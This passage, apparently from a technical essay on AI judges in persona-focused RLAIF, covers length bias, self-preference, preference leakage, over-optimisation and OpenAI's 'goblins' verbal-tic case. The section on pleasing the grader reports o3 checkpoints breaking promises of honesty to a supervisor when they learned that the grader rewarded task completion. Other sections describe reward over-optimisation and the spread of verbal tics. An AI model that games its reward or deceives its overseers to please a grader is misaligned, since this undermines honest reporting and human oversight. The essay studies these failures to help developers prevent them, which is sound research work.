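The two errors happen to cancel for the talkative patient. A penalty large enough to correct the judge's preferences for the terse patient makes it indifferent to length for the talkative one. A penalty of 0.2 would have worked for both patients if the judge had fully accounted for their personas, so the difficulty comes from the length bias combined with the persona's weak effect on the judge's preferences.

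Judges can also favor longer answers when the persona doesn't mention length. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) examines a set of preferences labelled for many personas. Preferred and rejected answers were similar in length overall, but the preferred ones were clearly longer for personas of AI professors. The paper suggests that this reflects an assumption that professors want every possible detail. Some professors do, but a busy one might prefer a two-line answer.

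### Remedies

#### Length-matched pairs

A judge can't choose between two answers by length if they are equally long, but models often miss a requested length. Only 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's first drafts and 60% of GPT-OSS-120b's came within 10% of the length that Zarei and colleagues had requested. The researchers then had a program count the words and return each draft with the size of the error until it fitted. With lengths controlled, the longer summary won 57% of decided comparisons instead of 74%. The order of the answers accounted for much of the remaining influence on the judges, so a developer who matches lengths still has to query the judge in both orders.

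Pairs matched for length work better for evaluation than for training. A reward model trained only on such pairs has no data on how to score a longer answer against a shorter one, but the policy can still produce longer answers. Matching also removes comparisons that are useful for personas, since a developer can't train a simulated patient to be terse using pairs in which both replies are equally long.

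#### Regression

A developer can estimate how reward rises with length across a dataset and subtract the trend. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a published version of this correction on five reward models. On a set of ordinary instructions, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them the new bias was larger than the old one.

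PPO and GRPO make one answer to a prompt more likely relative to other answers to the same prompt, so the relevant correlation between length and reward is the one within prompts. Averaging across personas can also mislead, because a correction can bring the average correlation to zero by penalizing length too much for talkative characters while still favoring it too much for terse ones.

#### Length penalties

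Subtracting a penalty for every token is simpler and shortens answers. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and increasing penalties. At the highest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, but accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The model also expressed more confidence, and its confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Training without the penalty caused none of this. Hedges use tokens, so a per-token penalty rewards the model for dropping them. An assistant with a candid persona might stop admitting uncertainty before it cuts any padding.

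A length penalty can also make a reward model worse if the model already favours concise answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), one recent reward model picked the correct solution to a maths problem 81% of the time when that solution was concise but only 56% when it was wordy.

Some methods vary how much length affects the reward from prompt to prompt. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on scoring mathematical reasoning, describes one that separates length from quality in the reward, then recombines them to suit the query. A version for personas could weight length differently for each character, but someone would still have to choose the weights.

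#### Instructions for each persona

The most direct remedy is to tell the judge what this persona wants. A judge prompt in *P-GenRM* has fields for the user's stated style requirements and for examples of answers the user previously preferred. For a terse patient, the requirement might be "Replies rarely exceed ten words. Do not reward extra detail."

This is the only one of the four remedies that treats length as part of the persona, and it requires almost nothing extra. It still depends on the judge following the instruction, and there is some reason to doubt that it will, because Kirk and colleagues' simulated users similarly favored longer replies. A developer can check this with the persona-swap test, using a short and a padded version of the same reply and swapping the terse persona for the talkative one.

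Where the persona implies a clear range of lengths, a word counter is more reliable than any judge. The developer could set a range for each persona and penalise only replies outside it. The judge would then choose between replies of acceptable length, so its bias would have less effect. This seems the most promising combination for persona training, but it needs the same check as the others. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the length and confidence of the trained policy's own answers. The developer should do this separately for each persona, because an average of 40 words could mean that a terse patient and a talkative one now both write 40.

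## The bias toward answers like the judge's own

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or text like it, more than quality warrants. A developer can measure an answer's length with a word counter, but it is much harder to notice that an answer won because it resembles the judge's own writing.

Suppose Qwen3-235B compares its own summary of the lotion reviews with another model's and picks its own. It might have picked that summary because it wrote it, or because it favours the style and would have picked a summary in that style whoever wrote it. Its summary might also be better, in which case the verdict is correct and shows no bias.

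In RLAIF the policy writes both answers, so favouring a familiar style could bias the judge's choice in every pair, but favouring answers solely for who wrote them could not.

### Telling bias from quality

A strong model that often prefers its own answers may do so because they are better. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) account for this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told who wrote them. The measure is the average rank an answer gets from the other seven judges, minus the rank its own author gives it.

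All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Here are three of them, with average ranks calculated from the published results:

| Judge | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank the others gave them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the other judges also put its answers near the top, so most of those votes were deserved. Their high rankings also limited how far Opus 5 could raise its own answers. An answer that others rank at 2.0 can rise only one place, and Opus 5 raised its answers by nearly that much. Its lower score therefore doesn't show that Opus 5 is a fairer judge than GPT-5.6 Sol.

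The comparison judges are also models and could make the same mistakes. A judge that rates one treatment best will recommend it in its own answer and rank answers that recommend it higher, which this measure counts as self-preference. Doctors' ratings could help settle the matter, but the doctors have not finished their review.

Awuni and colleagues applied the same idea to model families, and no judge saw its own text. When they compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen seemed heavily biased (16 points) and Yi not at all. Most of that difference arose because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse. When they compared different judges' support for the same family, Qwen and Yi each got 7.6 points more from their own family's judge. Across the four families, this extra support ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Judges can evidently favour text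 from other models in their own family.

### Why judges favour their own answers

#### Self-recognition

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) proposes that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The study used news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without special training. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after fine-tuning on 500 articles, and a model's preference for its own summaries rose almost linearly with its ability to recognise them.

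As a control, Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or vowel count of two summaries. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers take as evidence that fine-tuning itself did not create the link. But training for recognition also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, which could have moved both scores away from 0.5 together.

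They also labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary that carried their own name. The other dataset showed no clear effect, and neither did Llama 2. But in Ansari and colleagues' study, showing the newer judges the authors' names slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so being told who wrote what can't explain most of it.

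#### Familiarity

A language model can easily predict its own text. Perplexity measures this predictability as e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave each token a probability of about one half, and lower values mean more predictable text.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that judges favour answers with low perplexity and that this causes self-preference. They used conversations for which people had already chosen the better of two answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The difference, 0.520, is their measure of bias. This may be too high, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, and many of the remaining pairs were probably close calls.

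The study also calculated perplexity for six open models. Four of them favoured predictable (low-perplexity) text more strongly than people did. When perplexity was equal, those four treated their own and other models' answers much alike. This is the most direct evidence that style matters more than authorship, but it comes from old, weak models and excludes GPT-4, the most biased judge in the study, because its perplexities were unavailable.

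Awuni and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Text from the judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with 4 for other text. Adding predictability to their statistical model cut the effect of family by 61%. They warn against reading this as the share of the effect that predictability causes, since something else could make family text both more predictable and more often preferred.

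#### Real superiority

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used problems with checkable answers, so they knew when a judge was right to prefer its own answer. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right 96.6% of the time when it chose its own solution to a maths problem.

But when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because a strong model is seldom the one that is wrong. Among the models tested, the better ones at a task generally had more justified self-preference, and on maths and factual questions they also clung harder to their mistakes. (Nobody can check persona fit in this way, so a developer can't easily tell the two cases apart.)

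### Comparing equally wrong answers

A model that fails a problem may also be bad at judging solutions to it. Its votes for its own wrong answer could then be poor judgement with no self-preference involved. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, test for this by giving the judge other models' failures on the same question. For each question they calculate:

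surplus = s(own inferior answer) − s(another model's inferior answer)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the inferior answer over the same better one. If several other models also failed, s is the average of their probabilities. An average surplus near zero means the judge makes the same mistake whoever wrote the answer.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%. This was 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, so those must have received about 42.7%. More than two thirds of the apparent bias was therefore bad judging, but a real preference for its own answers remained. Gemma 2 9B showed no such preference on maths problems, where it gave its own wrong answers 40.8%, which was 1.6 points less than it gave other models' wrong answers.

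The abstract and introduction describe the paper's two headline figures differently, but the table of results makes their meaning clear. It has 54 combinations of judge and dataset:

- The 51% is the share that still shows statistically significant self-preference after the correction (28 of 54).
- The 89.6% is the average fall in the measured rate, relative to its original size. It matches the table if the four news-summary results are left out.

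The 89.6% is the average fall in measured self-preference, although the abstract presents it as the share of self-preference covered by the significant results. The average includes falls of more than 100%, from judges that preferred other models' errors to their own. Self-preference stayed significant in 28 combinations, about half the cases, and in those it fell by about 75% on average.

The correction reduced the rate by 99% on maths, but by only 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions about truthfulness. Persona fit is closer to the last two tasks, which are more open-ended. On those tasks, however, other language models decided which answer was inferior, and two answers that both lose to a third may not be equally bad.

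### Preference leakage

The risk for RLAIF is greater if the policy was trained on text from the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the model that supplies training text is related to the model that later judges the results. They fine-tuned small "student" models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had these larger models compare the students.

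Their leakage score measures how much better a student does with its own teacher as judge. Suppose GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60%, while Gemini gives the same student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini favours its own student equally, the leakage score for the pair is 20%. The results for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini were:

| Relation of the judge to the source of the training text | Leakage score |
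|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Source had itself learned from the judge's text, with new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

The judges could not recognise their students' answers. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time when asked whether a single answer came from its student, and 52.0% of the time on pairs. A small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the teachers' style was clearly in the text. The judges rewarded that style without being able to identify its source, which fits the familiarity explanation much better than self-recognition.

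How the student learned made a large difference. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text gave the 23.6%, while DPO on the teacher's choices between other models' answers gave only 5.2%. The DPO setup is closer to RLAIF, so its lower figure is reassuring. But a policy trained with PPO keeps writing new answers, so it may find more of what the judge prefers.

Persona training often combines the two. SUMFORU did, and its policy came from the same family as the judge, which may help explain why it gained less under a second judge. The policy's small size could also have contributed, because Li and colleagues saw the most leakage in their smallest students. They suggest that small models mainly learn the most frequent features, such as format. Leakage was also greater for writing and other subjective questions than for maths.

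Later work has not always found this bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of a dental hygiene coach, compares Claude and GPT judges on two small models trained with Claude-generated examples. Claude's judgements did not become consistently more favourable relative to GPT's as the number of examples rose from 1,000 to the full set. But 1,000 examples may already have been enough to teach Claude's style, and the comparison would not detect any favouritism present from the start.

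### What happens to distinct voices

The simulated depressed patient might reply "Maybe. I don't really bother with tea any more" or "I've noticed that even small comforts, like tea, feel distant lately." Both express the same loss of interest, but the second sounds like a chat model, so a judge may assign it a higher probability and prefer it. The same could happen with a teenager, a builder or a retired teacher. Because the judge's bias stays the same across personas, training pulls every character toward the judge's own phrasing.

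In Awuni and colleagues' data, the log-odds of winning were 0.144 higher for an answer that was one standard deviation more predictable. If a reward model learned that difference and training reached the best policy at β = 0.05, the odds of the more predictable phrasing would rise by a factor of e^(0.144/0.05), or about 18. Suppose a gruff patient starts with chatbot phrasing in 20% of replies and a talkative one in 60%. Training would raise these rates to 82% and 96%, shrinking the gap from 40 points to about 15.

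Real runs usually stop well short of this. Two answers from one policy also probably differ less in predictability than answers from different model families. The drift is still a prediction, because neither Feng and Jiang nor Abdulhai and colleagues reported whether their characters came to sound more alike.

If the replies did converge on answers like the judge's own, the judge that supplied the reward would be a poor choice for detecting it, because it would score those replies highly for the same reason it rewarded them. Another model might miss it too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) finds that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tend to match the model's self-reports, while human ratings of the same samples do not. A model that describes itself as terse and gloomy might therefore convince a judge more easily than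 it would convince a person.

A developer can check for drift without relying on a judge's preferences. They can use a small classifier, like the one Li and colleagues used, to identify the persona behind each reply before and after training. If its accuracy falls, the voices are converging. The developer can also track the perplexity of the policy's answers under the judge. A steady fall is a warning, though it could also happen because the policy is becoming more fluent.

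### Remedies

Nearly all the evidence on remedies comes from tests of judges, not from training runs. The main exception is an experiment on the SFT examples used before reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues replaced part of the teacher's text with human writing or other models' answers, leakage fell roughly in line with the teacher's share, with no safe threshold. A developer can reduce the risk by having a different model, or people, write these examples. The experiment did not continue into reinforcement learning, so how much of the benefit would last is unknown.

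#### A judge from another family

Changing the judge is most useful in evaluation, because the policy wasn't trained on the second judge's preferences. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) trains ranking models on one judge's scores and tests them with another. Under the second judge, a small model that had learned from a larger one beat the larger model by 0.194 on a ranking measure. The paper attributes this to the larger model having enough capacity to learn the first judge's quirks. The result is about ranking documents, but a policy could plausibly overfit to its judge in the same way.

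A judge from another family has its own familiar style. Using it as the source of reward breaks the link with the SFT examples if a model other than the judge wrote them, but the characters may then drift towards a different voice. Judges from different families can also have similar preferences. Li and colleagues found almost no leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, perhaps because both judges prefer similar text. Swapping one for the other might change very little.

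Agreement with people is an incomplete guide to choosing a judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that overall agreement scores can hide individual judges' peculiar preferences. Two judges that agree with people equally often could still push a policy in different directions.

#### Panels

If only one of three judges has a bias, averaging their scores cuts it to a third. The make-up of the panel also matters, since in Awuni and colleagues' tests, 18.5% of outcomes differed from a balanced panel's when one judge came from the same model family as one of the candidates. Wataoka and colleagues suggest giving a judge less weight when an answer is especially predictable to it, but they did not test this.

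Averaging scores from several judges does not remove a bias they all share. Soumik gave five judges the same content in plain prose and with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Four of them, from three companies, strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of these pairs, they chose it 73–97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. A panel of those four judges would still reward the builder for answering in bullet points.

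A little theoretical work supports using several judges in training. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies models retrained repeatedly on their own selected output. In its toy experiments, selecting by a balanced mix of two preferences preserved variety, while a heavily lopsided mix reduced it. *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling* (2025) instead trains the judges, using a group of three from different families. Neither paper trained a persona policy.

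#### Paraphrasing and reasoning

If the judge is responding to style, a neutral rewrite of both answers should help. Li and colleagues had a third model remove features of style before judging, and the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting had a similar effect. But on pairs labelled by people, paraphrasing didn't reduce GPT-4's bias towards its students:

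| Method | Excess errors in the students' favour |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 17.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Calibration on a separate set of examples | 7.3 |

A more basic problem for personas is that paraphrasing would remove much of what the judge is supposed to assess, for example by turning "Maybe. I don't really bother with tea any more" into neutral prose. Paraphrasing suits the shopping summaries better, because the choice of facts matters more there than the voice, but the rewriting model may still put both answers in its own style.

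Studies disagree on whether reasoning reduces a judge's bias toward its own answers. Chen and colleagues found that it substantially reduced votes for the judge's own wrong answers, and that long reasoning helped most. Roytburg and colleagues compared such votes with votes for other models' wrong answers and found no consistent benefit from reasoning, and Qwen judges often became more self-preferring. Reasoning probably makes the judge better at the task, but developers can't rely on it to remove a preference for familiar text.

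#### Human checks

Calibration did best in Li and colleagues' comparison because it measures the judge's error on separate examples and adjusts for it. The trusted-label corrections described earlier use a similar method. They have been used in training, though against biases other than self-preference. For persona fit, they would need labels from people who consider voice as well as quality.

People can also check for drift directly, without rating quality. They read unlabelled replies from several characters, some written before training and some after, and identify which character wrote each one. If they can tell the builder from the retired teacher in the replies written before training but not in the later ones, the reward has damaged the personas, even if the judge's scores have risen.

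## Over-optimised personas and traits that spread

A biased judge can do more damage in reinforcement learning than on a fixed set of pairs, where its mistakes affect only answers that already exist. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps generating new answers, so if the judge scores some wording too highly, training tends to find that wording and produce more of it, even without any intention to cheat.

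Over-optimisation means training on an imperfect reward past the point where the intended quality starts to fall, even though the reward keeps rising. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### When the reward rises and quality falls

Developers had often seen this happen, but measuring it carefully would have taken too many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised a policy against those with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. The gain in gold score closely followed this formula:

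gain = d × (a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Relative to that peak, the curve has the same shape for every a and b:

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% |
| Half | 95% |
| Equal | 100% |
| Double | 92% |
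| Four times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps. A run about 2.7 times the ideal length would therefore lose its whole gain. Larger reward models allowed the policy to go further before quality fell.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, in which features that used to accompany quality no longer do. Random error in the reward can't explain the fall. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, half of any rise in the score is real improvement and half is error, so quality still rises, but more slowly.

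In RLAIF, the judge takes the place of the gold model. The experiment therefore covers cases where the reward model departs from its judge, but not cases where the judge's preferences don't fit the persona. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this second kind of error. With such a judge, a simulated patient could fit its persona less well even while the judge rates it higher.

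Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that a formula of the same form fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

More labels help surprisingly little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the achievable gain that grows roughly with:

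√(min(K, ln(pM)))

Once the allowed KL divergence K exceeds ln(pM), moving further from the starting model brings no more real gain. Here M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M only from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data justifies about twice the divergence.

The factor p matters for personas because a label made for one shopper may be of little use for another. With M = 3,000 comparisons, ln(pM) is 8.0 if all of them are relevant (p = 1) but 3.4 if one in a hundred is (p = 0.01). The derivation uses artificial, randomly distributed rewards. In experiments with real models, the best gain grew roughly as predicted, but Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy with PPO.

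### How a trait becomes a stock phrase

Bai and colleagues saw over-optimisation in the first RLAIF assistants. Models trained for too long answered harmful prompts too harshly or added boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of these answers. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model firmly rejected the idea, then assured the user that they were valued exactly as they were and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

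Some of the principles given to the judge asked for warmth, which is reasonable to reward. A likely explanation for the boilerplate is that a warm sentence that suits any prompt can raise the reward on every prompt. Suppose a reassuring sentence adds 0.1 to the reward, while a good explanation of what is wrong with a request adds 0.5 but has to be different each time. Over 100 prompts, training reinforces the same reassuring words 100 times by a small amount, and each explanation once by a larger amount. Only the general skill of explaining carries over from one prompt to the next.

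The phrase spreads slowly at first, because a policy that rarely writes it is rarely rewarded for it. The spread speeds up as the phrase becomes common, then stops when nearly every answer contains it, because few answers without it are left to compare against. By then, nothing reduces its use either. The judge evaluates only one or two answers at a time, so it can't detect that the last thousand ended the same way, though a daily user can.

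Chance may decide which trait takes over. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, which he calls a toy project, Zhong (2026) had a small Qwen model score its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, then trained it on those scores. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting personas ranged from a blissful lover of the universe to a party loyalist. One run learned to announce that its answer was complete and deserved "a full Band 10/10". A persona judge with clear criteria should restrict the outcomes much more, but a developer who trains only once can't tell which quirks would appear again.

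### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case of a persona reward going wrong, in which the company's released models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

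GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, and this time OpenAI traced much of it to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. The prompt for that personality included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt explained some of this, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

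If the words had no connection to the reward, roughly half the datasets should have shown a positive difference by chance. The figure doesn't show how large the difference was or prove that the reward responded to the words themselves. Answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the use of "goblin" and "gremlin" rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. Outputs from reinforcement learning could also be reused as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which would make a later model more likely to repeat the habit. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. Further investigation also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

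OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 despite never offering the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward came from a pairwise AI judge, a reward model trained on human labels, or something else. The case is good evidence that rewarding a persona can produce a verbal tic that spreads beyond the persona. Without knowing the source of the reward, we can't conclude that AI preference labels are especially likely to cause this, since human raters might also like a goblin reference the first time they see one.

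### Caricature and leakage

The goblins involve two separate faults, caricature and leakage. Caricature happens within the persona, when training exaggerates a feature until the character becomes less believable or useful. A nerdy mentor might reasonably mention a goblin once, but not in every explanation. A depressed patient who sighs before every sentence has the same problem. Leakage is the spread of the persona's features to answers outside it that should not have them, such as a sigh in a summary of lotion reviews.

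Either fault can occur alone. A model may play a patient as a caricature and still write ordinary summaries, or it may play the patient well and write slightly gloomier summaries as a result. Spread is less of a problem for an assistant's own character, which the developer wants to appear everywhere, though a joke that suits a chat may still be out of place in a legal document.

#### Why traits leak

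One cause is that all personas share the same weights. As a simplified example, let the log-odds of using a creature word be:

s + n × (1 with the Nerdy prompt, 0 without it)

Here s is the general tendency to use the word and n is the extra tendency under the Nerdy prompt. If training rewards the word only under that prompt, each update raises s and n equally, because both contribute to the rewarded answers. When the log-odds have risen by 2 with the prompt, they have also risen by 1 without it. A rare word would then be about 7.4 times as common with the prompt and 2.7 times as common without it. OpenAI saw nearly equal proportional growth in the two settings, which in this example would mean that almost all of the change was in s. No reward pushed s back down, because the Nerdy reward didn't score ordinary answers.

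*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* discusses the hypothesis that reinforcement strengthens both the rewarded output and the internal features a model uses to simulate a persona. If a feature for whimsical storytelling produced the goblins, strengthening it would also produce trolls and ogres. That fits OpenAI's list, although the reward could have favoured each creature separately.

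Traits can also spread through reused data, but they probably don't grow this way without a reward that favours them. *Iterative finetuning is mostly idempotent* describes experiments that repeatedly trained models on text written by their predecessors. Traits usually faded or stayed about the same, and they grew in only 12 of 270 trials that used synthetic documents. The goblins may therefore have grown during reinforcement learning and merely survived in the fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 can't confirm this, because its training may have included both the old data and the old reward.

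Leakage can also be useful. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in areas including health and education, and the traits carried over to many tests outside those areas. Developers who train an assistant's character rely on the same effect, because they can't train a model to be candid on every possible question individually.

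### Learning to please the grader

A policy can learn to infer what its grader rewards and produce that, which is more general than learning any one trait. When the grader's judgements are correct, this looks the same as doing the task properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish the two.

Researchers fine-tuned two copies of an OpenAI o3 checkpoint, each on a different set of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed those preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

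An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, whereas a model that valued honesty would have kept its promise in both cases.

These checkpoints came from a run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, and the grader was not a persona judge. The result also may not hold for every model. vigji (2026) tried the method on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not find the effect.

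Persona training could still encourage the same habit, because each persona calls for different answers but the same judge usually scores them all. A policy might learn what durability-minded buyers, bargain hunters and worried parents each want from a review. It might also learn to appeal to the judge by stating outright that a product suits or conflicts with the persona, as in Feng and Jiang's wig summary, and do this for every persona.

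*Physics of RL* gives a reason to expect the shared strategy to do better as training becomes more varied. In its toy model, a habit that works in only one environment is reinforced only there, while reasoning about the reward is reinforced everywhere. With enough variety, such reasoning can dominate even if it is very rare at the start. Adding more personas is a sensible way to stop a policy memorising a few characters, but it might also favour pleasing the judge, though nobody has tested this on a persona policy.

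So far, explanations like this have been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that aims to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. For a trait like the goblins, such measurements could help a developer decide whether to change the reward, the prompts or the data.

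Grader-pleasing may be hard to train away. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a policy that predicts the grader correctly earns full reward, so training has nothing to penalise. If a developer notices that the judge favours patients who sigh and corrects it, a policy that has learned to please the judge may drop the sighs but still aim to please the judge.

### Remedies

#### Stopping early

The easiest remedy is to save the policy at regular intervals and release the version that scores best on a measure other than the training reward. A developer can err towards an earlier version because, by Gao and colleagues' formula, stopping at half the ideal KL divergence loses only 5% of the gain.

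Average quality scores can miss a verbal tic, though. One mention of a goblin barely lowers the rating of a good explanation, and a policy may pick up the habit before it has finished learning the persona. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports a similar problem in four test environments, where normal performance sometimes held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut became more common. The measure used to decide when to stop training should therefore include counts of repeated phrases across many answers.

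#### A stronger KL penalty

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted much like early stopping in their experiments. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty, although they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A stronger penalty also restrains good traits along with bad ones. Take a tic and a wanted trait that each appear in 1% of the starting model's answers. The tic adds 0.1 to the reward and the wanted trait adds 0.5. At the best policy for the penalised reward, their shares would be:

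| Penalty coefficient β | Tic | Wanted trait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 60% |

Doubling the penalty removes more than half of the tic, but the wanted trait is then missing from 40% of answers. A limit on the total KL divergence also may not catch small, well-targeted changes, because raising a word from 1% of answers to 10% can add as little as 0.14.

The penalty is more promising against leakage. A developer can mix ordinary prompts into training and penalise the policy for moving away from the starting model on those prompts, which would reduce the general tendency s in the example above. This works only if the starting model doesn't already have the unwanted trait. If its fine-tuning data is already full of goblins, the penalty will help preserve them.

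#### Refreshed labels

Collecting labels on the policy's latest answers keeps a reward model from becoming stale. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b × d × ln k to the gain, where d is the total distance the policy moves and b is a constant. Two rounds covering the same total distance as the single-round peak would produce a gain 69% larger than at that peak. The estimate assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

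New labels from the same judge correct the reward model's mistakes but repeat the judge's own. To correct those, the developer also has to use different labellers or a better prompt. Bai and colleagues rewrote some of their principles to discourage accusatory and over-reactive answers, and the model's behaviour seemed to improve, though they judged this only by reading its answers.

#### Audits of rewarded wording

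Other developers can easily copy OpenAI's audit. For each word or phrase, they compare the average reward of answers that contain it with the average reward of answers to the same prompt that don't. A search over thousands of words will turn up many differences by chance, so developers should check the strongest candidates on new answers.

Editing the response gives a stronger test. If replacing "a little goblin in the code" with "a little bug in the code" lowers the score and nothing else has changed, the reward favours the word "goblin". A person still has to decide whether that is a fault, because some word preferences suit the persona. For example, a simulated depressed patient will rightly earn more reward for saying "tired" than "great".

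This is probably the best remedy for stock phrases, and a developer can run it early in training. It is much weaker against traits without fixed wording, such as flattery or gloom. Deleting the offending words from reused data has a similar limit. In Qureshi's summary of Owain Evans's research, a model taught to prefer owls wrote apparently meaningless number sequences, which a filter for the word "owl" would leave unchanged. Training another model on such data can still pass on the preference.

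#### Tests without the persona prompt

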